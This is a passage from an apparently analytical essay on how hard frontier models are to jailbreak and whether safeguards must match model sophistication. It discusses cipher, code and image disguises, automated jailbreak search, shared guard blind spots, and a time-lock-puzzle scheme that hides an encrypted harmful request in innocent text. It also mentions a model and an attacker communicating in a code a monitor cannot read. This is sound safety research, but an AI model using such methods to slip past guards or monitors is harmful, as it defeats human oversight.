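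Some of these jailbreaks were much harder to find than others. An expert using a publicly known weakness took 10 minutes to get one system to help with biological misuse. Doing the same with a system released six months later took over seven hours and a new kind of jailbreak, about 40 times as much effort. This comparison covers only two systems and one of the most heavily defended subjects, so it does not show a general rate of progress. AISI found much less improvement in other subjects, at some companies, and in open models.

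AISI also directly compared models' capability with their resistance to attacks. The attacks came from a public competition, apparently the one that the security company Gray Swan (2025) describes. In that competition, people made 1.8 million attempts to get 22 models to misbehave as agents, and about 62,000 succeeded. A model's score on the science test GPQA explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). AISI concluded that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much effort a company puts into them.

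That is far below the 83% in Panfilov and colleagues' experiment, but the two figures measure different things. Panfilov and colleagues gave every target the same safety instructions, included some very weak models, and left out the four that fitted worst. AISI used human attacks selected from the competition. Capability can affect resistance to automated persuasion and still be a poor predictor of which company's product is easiest to break.

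### What it costs to find a universal jailbreak

In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) at the research nonprofit FAR.AI measured how hard it is to find universal jailbreaks. They collected 67 common jailbreak techniques and made 1,000 random combinations of them, plus 500 chosen by an experienced red-teamer. In July 2026, they tested these combinations on the flagship models of four companies, using harmful requests in five domains: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives, and cyberattacks. A combination counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the 72 requests in any one domain.

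| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks in 500 expert combinations | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |

Expertise made a large difference against the two weaker systems. Against Grok 4.5, about 6% of the random combinations were universal jailbreaks, compared with 77% of the expert's, so someone who knows which techniques tend to work would probably pay much less than $58.

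The results varied more by company than by the age of the model. Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreaks in the previous OpenAI and Anthropic models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, either. But Grok 4.5 was no clear improvement on Grok 4.3. The expert's combinations included 10 universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, but Grok 4.5 had a similar or greater number in each of the other four domains. Targeted work on biology is a more likely explanation than a general increase in capability, which should help in more than one domain. AISI also found biology better defended than other subjects.

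The $14,000 figure is a statistical estimate, since nobody found a jailbreak at that price. When 1,000 random attempts produce no success, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000, at 95% confidence. Timm and colleagues calculated what an attacker would spend on average at that rate. If they had tried 10,000 combinations and again found nothing, the estimate would have been about ten times higher, even if the models were the same. The figure is best read as a lower limit on the average cost of this kind of search.

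The smaller figures are also rough. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement, puts the cost of a cyber jailbreak for Grok 4.5 at $24, while a more elaborate calculation in the technical report gives $206. The higher figure includes the cost of confirming that a jailbreak is reliable and allows for near-duplicates. Both figures assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software. The models ranked the same under all the assumptions Timm and colleagues tried.

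FAR.AI's test also left out attacks that adapt to the target's replies, which can be especially effective against well-defended models. AISI's experts could adapt their attacks, so their finding a universal jailbreak in every system they tested does not contradict FAR.AI's finding none in some later ones.

### Break rates in late 2026

More recent figures come from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which in December 2026 listed results for 54 models on chemical and biological misuse. It gives the chance that a single attempt at a jailbreak succeeds. Three of the newest models had these rates:

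| Model | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

These rates show that jailbreaks still sometimes work on the newest models. They can't be compared directly with FAR.AI's counts because they don't measure whether any one method works across most requests.

In Gray Swan's public competition in November 2026, the success rate per attempt ranged from 0.3% against GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need about 230 attempts against GPT-6.1 Terra for an even chance of at least one success, and about 6 against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Real attempts are not independent, because people learn from their failures and some requests are harder than others. Only 1,179 of the 4,508 participants succeeded at least once.

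### More openings can still be harder to find

New abilities can add ways around refusal even as jailbreaks become harder to find, because the difficulty of finding one at random depends on the fraction of requests that work. Suppose the bookshop's old chatbot understands 100 forms of request, and 20 of them get it to name a murderer. Someone trying forms at random needs 5 tries on average. The new chatbot understands 5,000 forms, and 50 of them work. More than twice as many forms now work, but finding one at random takes 100 tries on average.

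Work on ciphers and other new abilities mostly concerns how many openings there are, while the hours AISI recorded and the prices FAR.AI estimated indicate how hard it is to find one. The coverage gap G can gain new forms even as each successful attack takes more time or money to discover. G may therefore contain openings even when they are hard to find, and discovering a new one doesn't show that a model's safeguards have become weaker overall.

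Evidence from deployed systems suggests that how hard a model is to jailbreak depends more on safety work than on capability. Capability probably helps a model resist persuasion, and it seems to help safety training carry over to slightly unfamiliar attacks. But it can also help attackers. AISI gives the example of an attacker and a capable model communicating in a code that a weaker monitoring model can't read.

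Making jailbreaks hard to find protects a system only until someone shares one. The 10-minute break in AISI's tests was quick because the weakness was already public. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, write that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they learn of it, but researchers lack a safe and reliable way to report one. Fixing an open model does little, because people who have already downloaded it can keep using the vulnerable version.

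## What safety–capability parity means, and the argument for it

Companies have made some jailbreaks slow and expensive to find without closing every gap. In 2023, Wei and colleagues had a more complete defence in mind when they concluded that safety mechanisms should be as sophisticated as the underlying model. Their abstract refers to a need for parity, but they are more tentative in the passage that argues for it, where they put a question mark in the heading and write that parity "may be necessary" against adversarial use.

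The most specific version of the parity claim in *Jailbroken* is that covering every possible attack will probably require safeguarding future models with models of at least similar sophistication. That is a high standard, and a company that only wants to make attacks harder may not need parity. The words "at least" leave open whether parity would be enough.

### Four readings of "sophisticated"

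Wei and colleagues do not define "sophisticated", and there are at least four things a safeguard could match.

| Reading | What the safeguard must match |
|---|---|
| General ability | The model's overall knowledge and reasoning |
| Computing effort | The amount of computation the model spends on a request |
| Reading | Every language, code and type of file the model can take in |
| Breadth of safety training | Every kind of input on which the model has skills |

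Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, ask for a safeguard with the same general ability as the model. They propose an AI system without goals of its own that would estimate the probability that another system's answer causes harm, and withhold the answer if the probability is too high. This guardrail must be "at least as cognitively capable as the AI it guards", so that the other system cannot easily get around it. Their concern is therefore both AI agents that try to evade their guardrails and people who misuse a model.

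The main proof in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) uses computing effort as its measure and concerns filters that run much faster than the model. A less capable system can still match a more capable one in computing effort by spending longer on each request. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists extra computing resources as one way to help less capable systems oversee more capable ones, but cautions that this might not work for superhuman systems.

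The reading requirement fits Wei and colleagues' example of a filter that cannot decode Base64 and so cannot flag a harmful request written in it. The need for broad safety training fits their diagnosis of mismatched generalization, and it applies to the model's own refusals as well as to any separate classifier, which many researchers call a guard.

A safeguard can meet some of these requirements and fail others. Suppose the bookshop checks every message with a guard that is an exact copy of its chatbot. The guard has the same general ability as the chatbot and uses as much computation on each message. But the chatbot also accepts photographs, and the shop's software passes only typed text to the guard. When a customer uploads a photograph of a handwritten note asking who the murderer is, the guard receives an empty message. The shop then sends the guard the photographs too, so it can read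 everything the chatbot reads. The guard still lets the note through, because it has the same safety training as the chatbot, and none of that training involved handwriting.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Blind, Not Weak*, found both problems in real guards. They disguised harmful requests in eleven ways, six of which put the request inside an image. Text-only guards blocked none of the image requests. When the protected model first transcribed the images for them, they blocked 67% to 90%. A guard that already accepted images gained much less from the transcripts, which suggests that the text-only guards had failed mainly because they lacked access to the requests.

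Code caused a different problem. The guards blocked 97.4% of harmful requests in plain language but only 43.4% of the same requests rewritten as programming tasks, even though they received the code as text. It is not clear that better reading ability would help, but training on harmful requests written as code might.

### The argument in four premises

The argument for parity is easier to test when it is set out in steps. Most of the reasoning comes from *Jailbroken*, though the paper does not arrange it this way.

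1. The model can process some inputs that the safeguard cannot.
2. Attackers can find those inputs.
3. The safeguard cannot act on harm that it cannot detect.
4. The answer is still useful to the attacker.

If all four are true, an attacker can get useful harmful answers from a model whose safeguard is less sophisticated than the model itself. A defender who wants to use a simpler safeguard needs to make only one of the four false.

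### Recognizing harm with less ability

A safeguard may not need all the model's abilities, because recognizing harm can be easier than producing it. A shop assistant can see that a reply names the murderer in a detective novel without being able to write one. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, note that using one AI system to oversee another has shown promise on tasks where checking a solution is easier than generating it. A safeguard can also make coarser judgments than an expert. Grading a bomb design takes expertise, as Nikolić and colleagues point out, but a safeguard can block every bomb design without grading it.

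Clear instructions can make up for some lack of ability. *OOD-MMSafe* (2026) tested whether models notice dangerous consequences that a request does not state. Gemma-3-12B, a fairly small model, failed in only 2.9% of cases when given a written safety policy for the relevant category, a rate comparable to or better than that of frontier models such as GPT-5.1. However, somebody had to anticipate the category and write the policy.

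A guard has to understand a message before it can judge it. An assistant who cannot read Welsh will not notice that a Welsh sentence names the murderer, even if the same sentence would be easy to judge in English. Developers also cannot assume that understanding is easier than generating for a language model. *The Generative AI Paradox* (2023) reports experiments in which models were better at generating text and images than at understanding them, though the results varied by task. Harm can also be hard to spot in an answer that is easy to read. Ball and colleagues imagine a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending that a company exclude clients with certain characteristics.

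A second objection is that a guard can specialize. A guard against biological weapons does not need to write software or translate poetry. But specializing only reduces the subjects a guard must know, and attackers can still present those subjects in any form the model understands. Suppose a model handles 50 subjects in 200 forms, which makes 10,000 combinations. A guard that specializes in one subject has to handle only 200 of them, but an attacker could get past it with any form it cannot read.

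These objections seriously weaken the demand that a guard match the model's general ability, but they have much less force against the demand that it be able to read what the model reads.

### Whether attackers will find the openings

A gap in a model's safeguards does no harm if nobody finds it. Timm and colleagues' random search, for example, found no universal jailbreak in two of the four flagship models.

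Determined attackers do not search at random, though. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) cites an experiment by Nasr and colleagues, who attacked 12 recently published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection (instructions hidden in material that a model reads). Their attacks got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time, although most of the original publications had reported almost no successful attacks. The original tests were evidently a poor measure of what a persistent attacker could do.

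The protected model can also help attackers search for disguises. Wei and colleagues asked models to disguise a request in a way the models would still understand. Claude suggested Base64, and GPT-4 suggested leetspeak in Spanish. The researchers also had GPT-4 pick out the words that a content filter would probably flag, so that they could split those words into pieces. They expected an arms race in which models help generate attacks on their own safeguards. If so, a more capable model gives attackers more disguises to try and better help in finding them.

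How far the second premise holds therefore depends on the attacker's skill and budget. The premise is safest to assume where one success would be very damaging, as with help towards a biological weapon, and where well-funded groups have reason to keep trying.

### Blocking whatever the guard cannot read

A guard's mistakes matter most when other protection depends on its classification. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) describes a system that gave extra protection only to prompts a classifier flagged as risky. The classifier passed 116 of 300 harmful requests as safe, so they reached the model with no defence. The researchers then removed the classifier and applied the protection to every prompt, accepting that its drawbacks would also affect harmless requests.

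The same idea gives the best reply to the third premise. A guard that blocks every message it cannot decode doesn't have to detect the harm in those messages.

Ashby's Law of Requisite Variety, a principle from cybernetics (the study of control systems), does not rule out such a simple guard. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites the law, by which a control system must generally be at least as complex as the system it controls if safety guarantees are to be possible. In its simplest form, the law concerns cases in which different disturbances need different responses. For example, a thermostat with only four settings cannot keep a room at one temperature if it faces 12 conditions that each need their own setting. A guard can handle every harmful message with the same response, which is to block it. Even a very simple guard can therefore be completely safe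 by blocking everything, and it needs more complexity only to let harmless messages through.

The cost of blocking unreadable text is therefore in false refusals. One way to detect such text is to measure its perplexity, which is how unexpected a language model finds it:

perplexity = exp( −(1/n) · Σ ln p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) )

Here n is the number of tokens, and p is the probability the model assigned to each token given the tokens before it. If the model assigned every token a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20. Text in a code the model has not learned has a much higher perplexity, so a filter can block any text above a threshold.

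*Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) found that filters of this kind flagged about one in ten ordinary prompts. If one prompt in 10,000 is an attack, a filter with that error rate blocks about 1,000 harmless prompts for each attack it has a chance to catch. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), a Google paper, describes the same difficulty, since computer code, web addresses and mathematics can all have high perplexity. Google's filter worked extremely well against an attack that produces gibberish but poorly against attacks in readable language.

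The bookshop loses almost nothing by rejecting ciphers, but a programming assistant cannot reject everything that looks odd. In experiments by Zhang, Wang and colleagues, the guard Llama Guard 3 blocked 94% of harmful requests whether they were in plain language or code, partly because it flagged code more readily in general. It flagged 10% of harmless requests in plain language and 61% of the same requests rewritten as code.

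A guard that blocks whatever it cannot read must also notice when it has failed to read something. Wei and colleagues mention steganography, which hides a message inside innocent text. A guard can read the innocent text and find nothing to block. For image classifiers, *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (2021) proves that rejecting manipulated inputs is nearly as hard as classifying them correctly, provided the system must still handle ordinary images. This is only an analogy for language models, because the proof assumes a limit on how far an attacker can move an input from the original, and jailbreaks have no agreed limit of that kind.

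Finally, the third premise covers only safeguards that work by recognizing harm. *Guardrails Between Agents* contrasts these with external guardrails, which limit what an AI agent can do, whatever it is disposed to do. If the bookshop's chatbot had no access to the last chapters and had not learned the endings elsewhere, no disguised request could make it reveal the murderer's name. Such limits do not need to match the model's sophistication, but they are hard to apply when the dangerous knowledge is mixed with knowledge that makes the model useful.

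### Answers too garbled to use

The fourth premise fails if getting past the safeguard ruins the answer. Nikolić and colleagues found that some jailbreaks make models much less accurate, but Zhu and colleagues found that this loss shrinks as models improve, so the objection is getting weaker.

The more relevant comparison is between how well a jailbreak evades a guard and how much it reduces the model's accuracy. Zhu and colleagues measured both on three Claude models that Anthropic protects with classifiers, using 25 harmful biology requests. Of the few methods that often got past the classifier, some complex ciphers succeeded 52% to 92% of the time but reduced the model's accuracy by roughly a third. If those ciphers had been the only options, attackers would have had to give up accuracy to evade the classifier.

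One method, Boundary Point Jailbreaking, avoided the trade-off. It uses an automated search to find text to put in front of a request, and it got past the classifier 92% to 100% of the time with a loss of accuracy below 5%. The model's answers did not get worse as the search found text that evaded the classifier more effectively. The fourth premise therefore holds for a well-resourced attacker, but only partly for someone who copies a cipher from the internet.

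### Whether parity would be enough

Boundary Point Jailbreaking also poses a problem for the parity argument. Zhu and colleagues think it works by steering the classifier without changing the question. If so, the classifier was able to read the harmful question and still let it through. A guard that reads everything the model reads could have the same weakness.

A guard can also match the model in ability and share its blind spots. Let p be the share of harmful requests that the model would answer, and q the share that the guard misses. The share that gets past both is

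P(both fail) = p·q + ρ · √( p(1 − p) · q(1 − q) )

where ρ is the correlation between their failures. If p and q are both 10% and the failures are independent, 1% of requests get through. If ρ is 0.5, 5.5% do. If ρ is 1, the guard misses exactly the requests that the model answers, and the full 10% get through.

Goel and colleagues studied how similar models' mistakes are. They started from an existing measure that corrects for the agreement expected by chance:

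k = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Agreement here means that both models are right or both are wrong. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on 82% of questions (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If they actually agree on 91%, k is 0.5. Goel and colleagues refined the measure to account for how likely each model is to choose each wrong answer. They applied it to 130 models, comparing each with models of similar accuracy from other developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes.

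They also had nine models judge other models' answers, and every judge gave higher scores to models that resembled it, even after adjusting for accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct but only 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, even though the Llama model did better on a multiple-choice version of the test.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) reached a similar result with over 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one public leaderboard, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. Models from the same company made more similar errors, as did more accurate models. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored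 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%, although 98.4% of the questions were answered correctly by at least one model.

These are all mistakes on test questions, but guards have a different task. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, tested whether guards catch the same requests that the model refuses. He rewrote 647 harmful requests at three levels of bluntness, keeping the intent the same. Gemma-4-31B answered 12 of them at least once in eight tries when they were worded bluntly and 340 when they were worded indirectly. The four text guards also flagged fewer requests as the wording softened, so they were weakest where the model was most willing to answer. Of 344 requests that the model refused when blunt but answered in a softer form, the guards let through between 153 and 321. Most of the answers were harmful, so the softer wording had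 not simply made the requests milder.

The best of these guards still missed 153 of the 344, even though it had about 120 billion parameters and the model it was protecting had 31 billion. Parameter count is only a rough guide to ability, but greater size did not solve the problem. Combining guards did not solve it either. With false alarms limited to 1% of harmless prompts, no pair that blocked a request when either guard flagged it beat the best single guard. In 15 of the 21 pairs, the two guards failed together more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

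Karne traced the shared blind spot to the model and the guards both relying on explicit wording as a sign of harm. When he shifted the internal activity of an 8-billion-parameter guard towards that of a blunt request, without changing the text, the share of indirect requests answered by the model that the guard flagged rose from 26% to 100%. Training the same guard on blunt and indirect versions of both harmful and harmless requests raised its detection rate on answered requests from 24% to 89%. This favours matching breadth of safety training rather than general ability, since the guard improved greatly without getting bigger.

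A guard that is a copy of the model it protects may also judge that model's actions too favourably. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) reports that models tend to rate an action more favourably when the layout of the conversation implies that it was their own. The effect was strongest for actions they had just generated, and small or absent for actions by other models or people. Presenting the exchange to the guard as somebody else's should therefore help, but it would not remove blind spots that come from shared training. Angell and colleagues found that strong jailbreaks transfer between models with similar internal representations, which also suggests that the guard may share the model's weaknesses.

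Parity alone also doesn't address competing objectives. A model made to begin its answer cheerfully may comply with a harmful request even though it fully understands the request and has learned to refuse it. A separate guard can help, mainly because it wasn't trained to be helpful to the user. But a guard can still show some of the behavior it is meant to counter. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) found that two of the ten guards he tested sometimes wrote harmful content instead of classifying the prompt. Both were language models that could generate free text. A guard that can output only a score cannot fail in this way, however simple it is.

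Ball and colleagues add a practical objection to a guard that matches the model. Someone would have to make sure the guard itself was safe, and a company with an equally capable and trustworthy guard might as well use it in place of the model. The objection is strongest against a guard that matches the model in general ability. A guard that matched it only in what it could read, or in the breadth of its safety training, could not do the model's work.

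### Two claims about scale

Wei and colleagues claim that scaling alone will not fix the problem, because more data and larger models do not guarantee that safety training generalizes as broadly as ability. Separately, they claim that scale can make mismatched generalization worse. Their introduction limits this second claim to cases where developers do not suitably extend safety training to the new areas.

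The difference shows up if the bookshop replaces its chatbot with a larger one and changes nothing else. Here are three invented outcomes:

| Chatbot | Forms it can read | Forms in which it reliably refuses | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| New, outcome A | 20 | 19 | 1 |
| New, outcome B | 20 | 16 | 4 |
| New, outcome C | 20 | 10 | 10 |

The first claim holds in all three outcomes, because some gap remains in each. Only outcome C supports the second claim. In outcome B, the gap becomes a smaller share of readable forms, but the number of forms in it does not fall.

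The second claim is also harder to test, since larger models usually come with different safety training. One part of the prediction did come true. Wei and colleagues suggested that a successor to GPT-4 might reliably follow instructions in ROT13, and GPT-4o could read that cipher when Handa and colleagues tested it. This shows that abilities spread to new forms of input, but not whether refusal spread with them. More capable models resisted persuasion attacks better, which is evidence against any general claim that scale makes models easier to jailbreak.

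The argument for parity needs only the first claim, since an attacker can use a shrinking gap until it closes. But scale affects a separate guard differently from the model's own refusals. Suppose the new chatbot refuses harmful requests in all 20 forms it can read, unless the customer also dictates a cheerful opening. The shop's old guard still reads only 10 of those forms, so it can now back up the chatbot's refusals in only half of the forms a customer might use, whereas before it covered them all.

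## What has been proved about training coverage and about filters

The argument for parity depends on informal premises about what safety training misses and what a guard can detect. Several groups have proved formal versions of parts of this argument. Their theorems are only as informative as the assumptions behind them, and some come close to assuming their conclusions.

### Harmful answers that remain possible

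Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024) begin their analysis in *Mission Impossible* with pretraining. They split a prompt into a concept, such as a tutorial on making a cake, and a query, which is the wording around it. When a bookshop customer asks for a quiz that names the murderer, the concept is the murderer's identity and the query is the request for a quiz.

Their first theorem concerns how closely a pretrained model reproduces the harmful material in its training text. They measure error as the distance between the model's probabilities for answers and the true ones, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). Let α be the share of pretraining prompts with harmful concepts. The overall error includes the error on these prompts, weighted by α, so with high probability

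error on harmful prompts ≤ (training error + g) / α

Here g allows for the difference between the training sample and new prompts, and it shrinks as the data grows. If the training error and g add up to 0.001 and α is 1%, the error on harmful prompts is at most 0.1, so the model has learned the harmful material well. If α is 0.1%, the limit rises to 1, which doesn't constrain the error. The theorem therefore assumes that pretraining contains a fair amount of harmful text, which is realistic for text from the open web but less so if the developer filters it heavily.

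The second theorem is about jailbreaks after safety training, and it needs three more assumptions.

Su and colleagues' theorem requires that the concept alone determine which answers are possible, and that the query change only their probabilities. They treat any wording that changes the possible answers as part of the concept, which makes this requirement nearly true by definition. But it also means the theorem does not clearly cover attacks that alter the meaning slightly, such as past-tense questions.

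Safety training must also leave harmful answers possible. This is plausible, because the usual reinforcement learning formula multiplies each answer's old probability by exp(r/β), which is never zero. But a possible answer can be too rare to matter in practice. If a chatbot handles 10 billion requests a day and gives a harmful answer to each with probability 10⁻¹⁵, one will appear about every 270 years on average.

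Finally, the attacker must be able to shift the model's output probabilities by a distance of up to ε by changing the query. Su and colleagues take ε as given, and their theorem does not explain why a query has the effect it has. Mismatched generalization would be one reason for a large ε, since an unfamiliar query might undo much of the effect of safety training.

Under these assumptions, the probability that a jailbreak exists is at least

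1 − κ · [1 − Φ(a + ε√(n − 1))]

Here n is the number of possible answers, Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and a grows with the number of harmful answers. The probability is over the models that training might produce, and κ measures how tightly those models cluster in the very safe region, compared with an even spread over all possible outputs. A jailbreak counts as successful once the total probability of harmful answers reaches a small threshold.

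Suppose there are 10,001 possible answers, 101 of them harmful, and the threshold is 1%. Then a is about 0. If ε is 0.02, the quantity in square brackets is 2.3%.

| κ | Guaranteed probability that a jailbreak exists |
|---|---|
| 1 | 97.7% |
| 10 | 77% |
| 50 | none (the formula gives a negative number) |

Su and colleagues call their theorem "Jailbreak is unavoidable", but it applies only when κ is small. Safety training tries to make κ large by pushing models into the very safe region. A company also ends up with one particular model rather than an even spread of models, so κ could be enormous, in which case the theorem would guarantee nothing. Among other limits, Su and colleagues acknowledge that their framework may not fully account for conversations of several messages and that what counts as harmful depends on culture and law.

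Because the penalty for moving away from the reference model helps keep harmful answers possible, they also changed the reference for harmful prompts. The new reference was the same model's response to a prompt that began with a safety reminder. Across 11 types of test on one set of harmful requests, the average attack success rate fell from 42.0% to 37.0%.

### The coverage gap as a lemma

Lian, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Intrinsic Ethical Vulnerability of Aligned Large Language Models*, tried to prove the coverage gap directly. They call an input "aligned" if it has the form that safety training uses, such as a particular chat layout. Their lemma is

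inputs in the safety data ⊆ aligned inputs ⊊ inputs in pretraining

The last symbol means that the aligned inputs are some, but not all, of the pretraining inputs. The proof mentions the small volume of safety data and its restricted formats, but the lemma follows from how Lian, Pan and colleagues define their terms. They call the remaining pretraining inputs "unaligned", so the aligned and unaligned groups cannot overlap, and the lemma holds as long as at least one input is unaligned.

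This claim about training data is realistic but weak. If the bookshop wrote its refusal examples only in English and its chatbot also learned Welsh, the lemma shows that the safety data lacked Welsh, but not that the chatbot answers harmful requests in Welsh. The lemma concerns neither A(t) nor R(t), the two rates that define the coverage gap G.

Lian and colleagues supply the missing link with a further theorem about the probability of answer y to input x:

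aligned inputs: P(y|x) = P_pre(y|x) · exp(S(x, y) − γD(x, y)) / Z(x)

all other inputs: P(y|x) = P_pre(y|x) · exp(−γD(x, y))

P_pre is the pretrained model's probability. S rewards safe answers, D penalises departures from the pretrained model, γ sets the weight of that penalty, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The second line does not include S, so on this account safety training has no effect on unaligned inputs.

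That is too strong, because safety training changes parameters that the model also uses for other inputs. Refusal can therefore carry over to those inputs, which may be why GPT-4 refused most harmful requests in Base64. The second line also lacks a normalising factor, so its probabilities generally add up to less than 1.

A useful theorem about coverage would have to predict how far refusal generalizes beyond the training examples, but Lian and colleagues in effect assume that it does not generalize at all.

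### Why safety might carry over less well than skill

In *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?*, Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026) suggest that ability could generalize further than safety, even when both are learned from the same training tasks, because the safe way to do a task may depend on its details in a more complicated way than the ordinary way does.

A courier who always delivers the bookshop's parcels by the shortest route will take much the same route to a new address as to the house next door. If she must also avoid flooded streets, neighbouring houses may need quite different routes, and knowing one route helps less in finding the other.

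The mathematical version uses a simple controlled system:

next state = A · state + B · action + D · disturbance

A, B and D are matrices. A task is a matrix Q that sets the penalty for each kind of deviation, and a fixed matrix R sets the penalty for acting. For each task, control theory gives a best rule, K(Q), for choosing an action from the current state. The "unsafe" rule does best on average under random disturbances, while the "safe" rule does best under the worst disturbances within a limit.

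Slutzky and colleagues compared how sharply each rule changes from task to task. The measure is the Lipschitz constant:

Lip(K) = the largest value of ‖K(Q₁) − K(Q₂)‖ / ‖Q₁ − Q₂‖

A large constant means that two similar tasks can need very different rules, which makes it harder to work out the rule for a new task from known ones. They proved that

Lip(K_safe) ≥ m³ / [‖A‖ (2 + 4‖B‖² ‖R⁻¹‖)] × Lip(K_unsafe)

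where m, between 0 and 1, measures how closely certain extreme values of the matrices coincide.

The proof assumes that the system settles quickly by itself, meaning that ‖A‖ is small. It also assumes that the matrices are symmetric and commute, which splits the problem into separate one-dimensional problems, and it needs a milder technical condition. Few real machines would meet these requirements exactly, but in simulations without them, the safe rule still had the larger constant.

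Even when its requirements hold, the theorem may not show that safety is harder. If m, ‖B‖ and ‖R⁻¹‖ are all 1, the multiplier is 1/(6‖A‖), and the theorem requires ‖A‖ to be below about 0.26. At ‖A‖ = 0.02, the safe rule's constant is at least 8.3 times the unsafe one's. At ‖A‖ = 0.2, the multiplier is only 0.83, so the safe rule could be smoother than the unsafe one.

The experiments used this simple system, a simulated drone, and a language model agent that handled customer records. In each one, a learner imitated either a teacher that followed safety requirements or one that ignored them, and the researchers measured how far the learner departed from its teacher. The language model agent was a Llama 3.2 model with 1 billion parameters, and its teacher was GPT-5.2. The agent's safety requirements included telling the user before saving personal information and warning about invalid email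 addresses.

| Setting | Teacher | Error on training tasks | Error on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled system | Safe | 2.16 | 4,018 |
| Controlled system | Unsafe | 1.36 | 33.8 |
| Drone | Safe (avoids dangerous areas) | 0.61 | 145 |
| Drone | Safe (copes with disturbances) | 0.71 | 194 |
| Drone | Unsafe | 0.33 | 24.8 |
| Customer records | Safe | 16.5 | 25.9 |
| Customer records | Unsafe | 15.8 | 16.9 |

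Errors can be compared only within a setting. On customer records, the error rose by 57% on new tasks with the safe teacher and by 7% with the unsafe one. The two learners did about equally well on the training tasks, so a developer who tested only those would have missed the problem.

The difference on customer records is much smaller than in the controlled system, and it was measured in one small model. The error includes any departure from the teacher, dangerous or not, so it is not a rate of unsafe actions. Slutzky and colleagues studied only learning by imitation, but developers also use reinforcement learning.

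Their result is closer to mismatched generalization than the other coverage theorems are, because it compares how ability and safety carry over. But it concerns doing legitimate tasks safely, and refusing a harmful request may be simpler. One short refusal suits almost every harmful request, so the complicated part is deciding which requests are harmful. It is still unknown whether that decision varies as sharply from task to task as a safe flight path does.

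### Time-lock puzzles

The theorems about filters use cryptography. Ball and colleagues showed that a filter much faster than the model it protects can miss harmful prompts, and they published a revised version of this work as *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026).

Their main tool is the time-lock puzzle, which anyone can solve, but only after a set amount of computing. The puzzle's maker has a shortcut. In the design that Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and David Wagner proposed in 1996, the solver squares a number repeatedly.

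Multiplying two secret primes, 23 and 47, gives n = 1,081. The calculation starts with 2, and each of its ten steps squares the current number and keeps the remainder after dividing by 1,081. The results are 4, 16, 256, 676, 794, 213, 1,048, 8, 64 and 853, so the solution is 853. Each squaring needs the result of the one before it.

Someone who knows the primes can skip most of this. Ten squarings raise 2 to the power 2¹⁰, or 1,024. Dividing 1,024 by (23 − 1) × (47 − 1) = 1,012 leaves 12, and 2¹² = 4,096 leaves 853 when divided by 1,081. In general, for primes p and q, a starting number r and t squarings,

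solution = r^(2^t) mod n = r^e mod n, where e = 2^t mod (p − 1)(q − 1)

"Mod" means the remainder after division. Real puzzles use primes so large that finding them from n should be infeasible. The maker's work then depends mainly on the size of n, while the solver's work grows in proportion to t.

Suppose t is one million. A model that can take one million steps in sequence solves the puzzle. A filter limited to one thousand steps completes 0.1% of the squarings. Running a thousand such filters in parallel would not help, even though they could take a million steps in total, because each squaring needs the result of the one before it.

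### Hiding a request in an innocent prompt

A filter could block any prompt that contains a long, strange number. The harder part of the proof therefore uses the randomness in a language model's output to hide the puzzle in ordinary text.

Suppose a program writes typical customer questions for the bookshop and tosses a coin to choose between "Could you suggest" and "Can you recommend". Anyone who knows how the program works can tell from the question how the coin landed. A question with 20 such choices can carry a 20-digit binary message without looking odd.

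Ball and colleagues build the hidden prompt, and a model that can read it, in four steps:

1. The attacker makes a time-lock puzzle and encrypts a harmful request with the puzzle's solution as the key.
2. The attacker converts the puzzle and the encrypted request into digits that look random.
3. A program that writes innocent prompts uses those digits in place of its coin tosses.
4. The model works back from the wording to the digits, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and answers it. If the decryption fails, as it almost always does with a real customer's question, the model answers the visible question.

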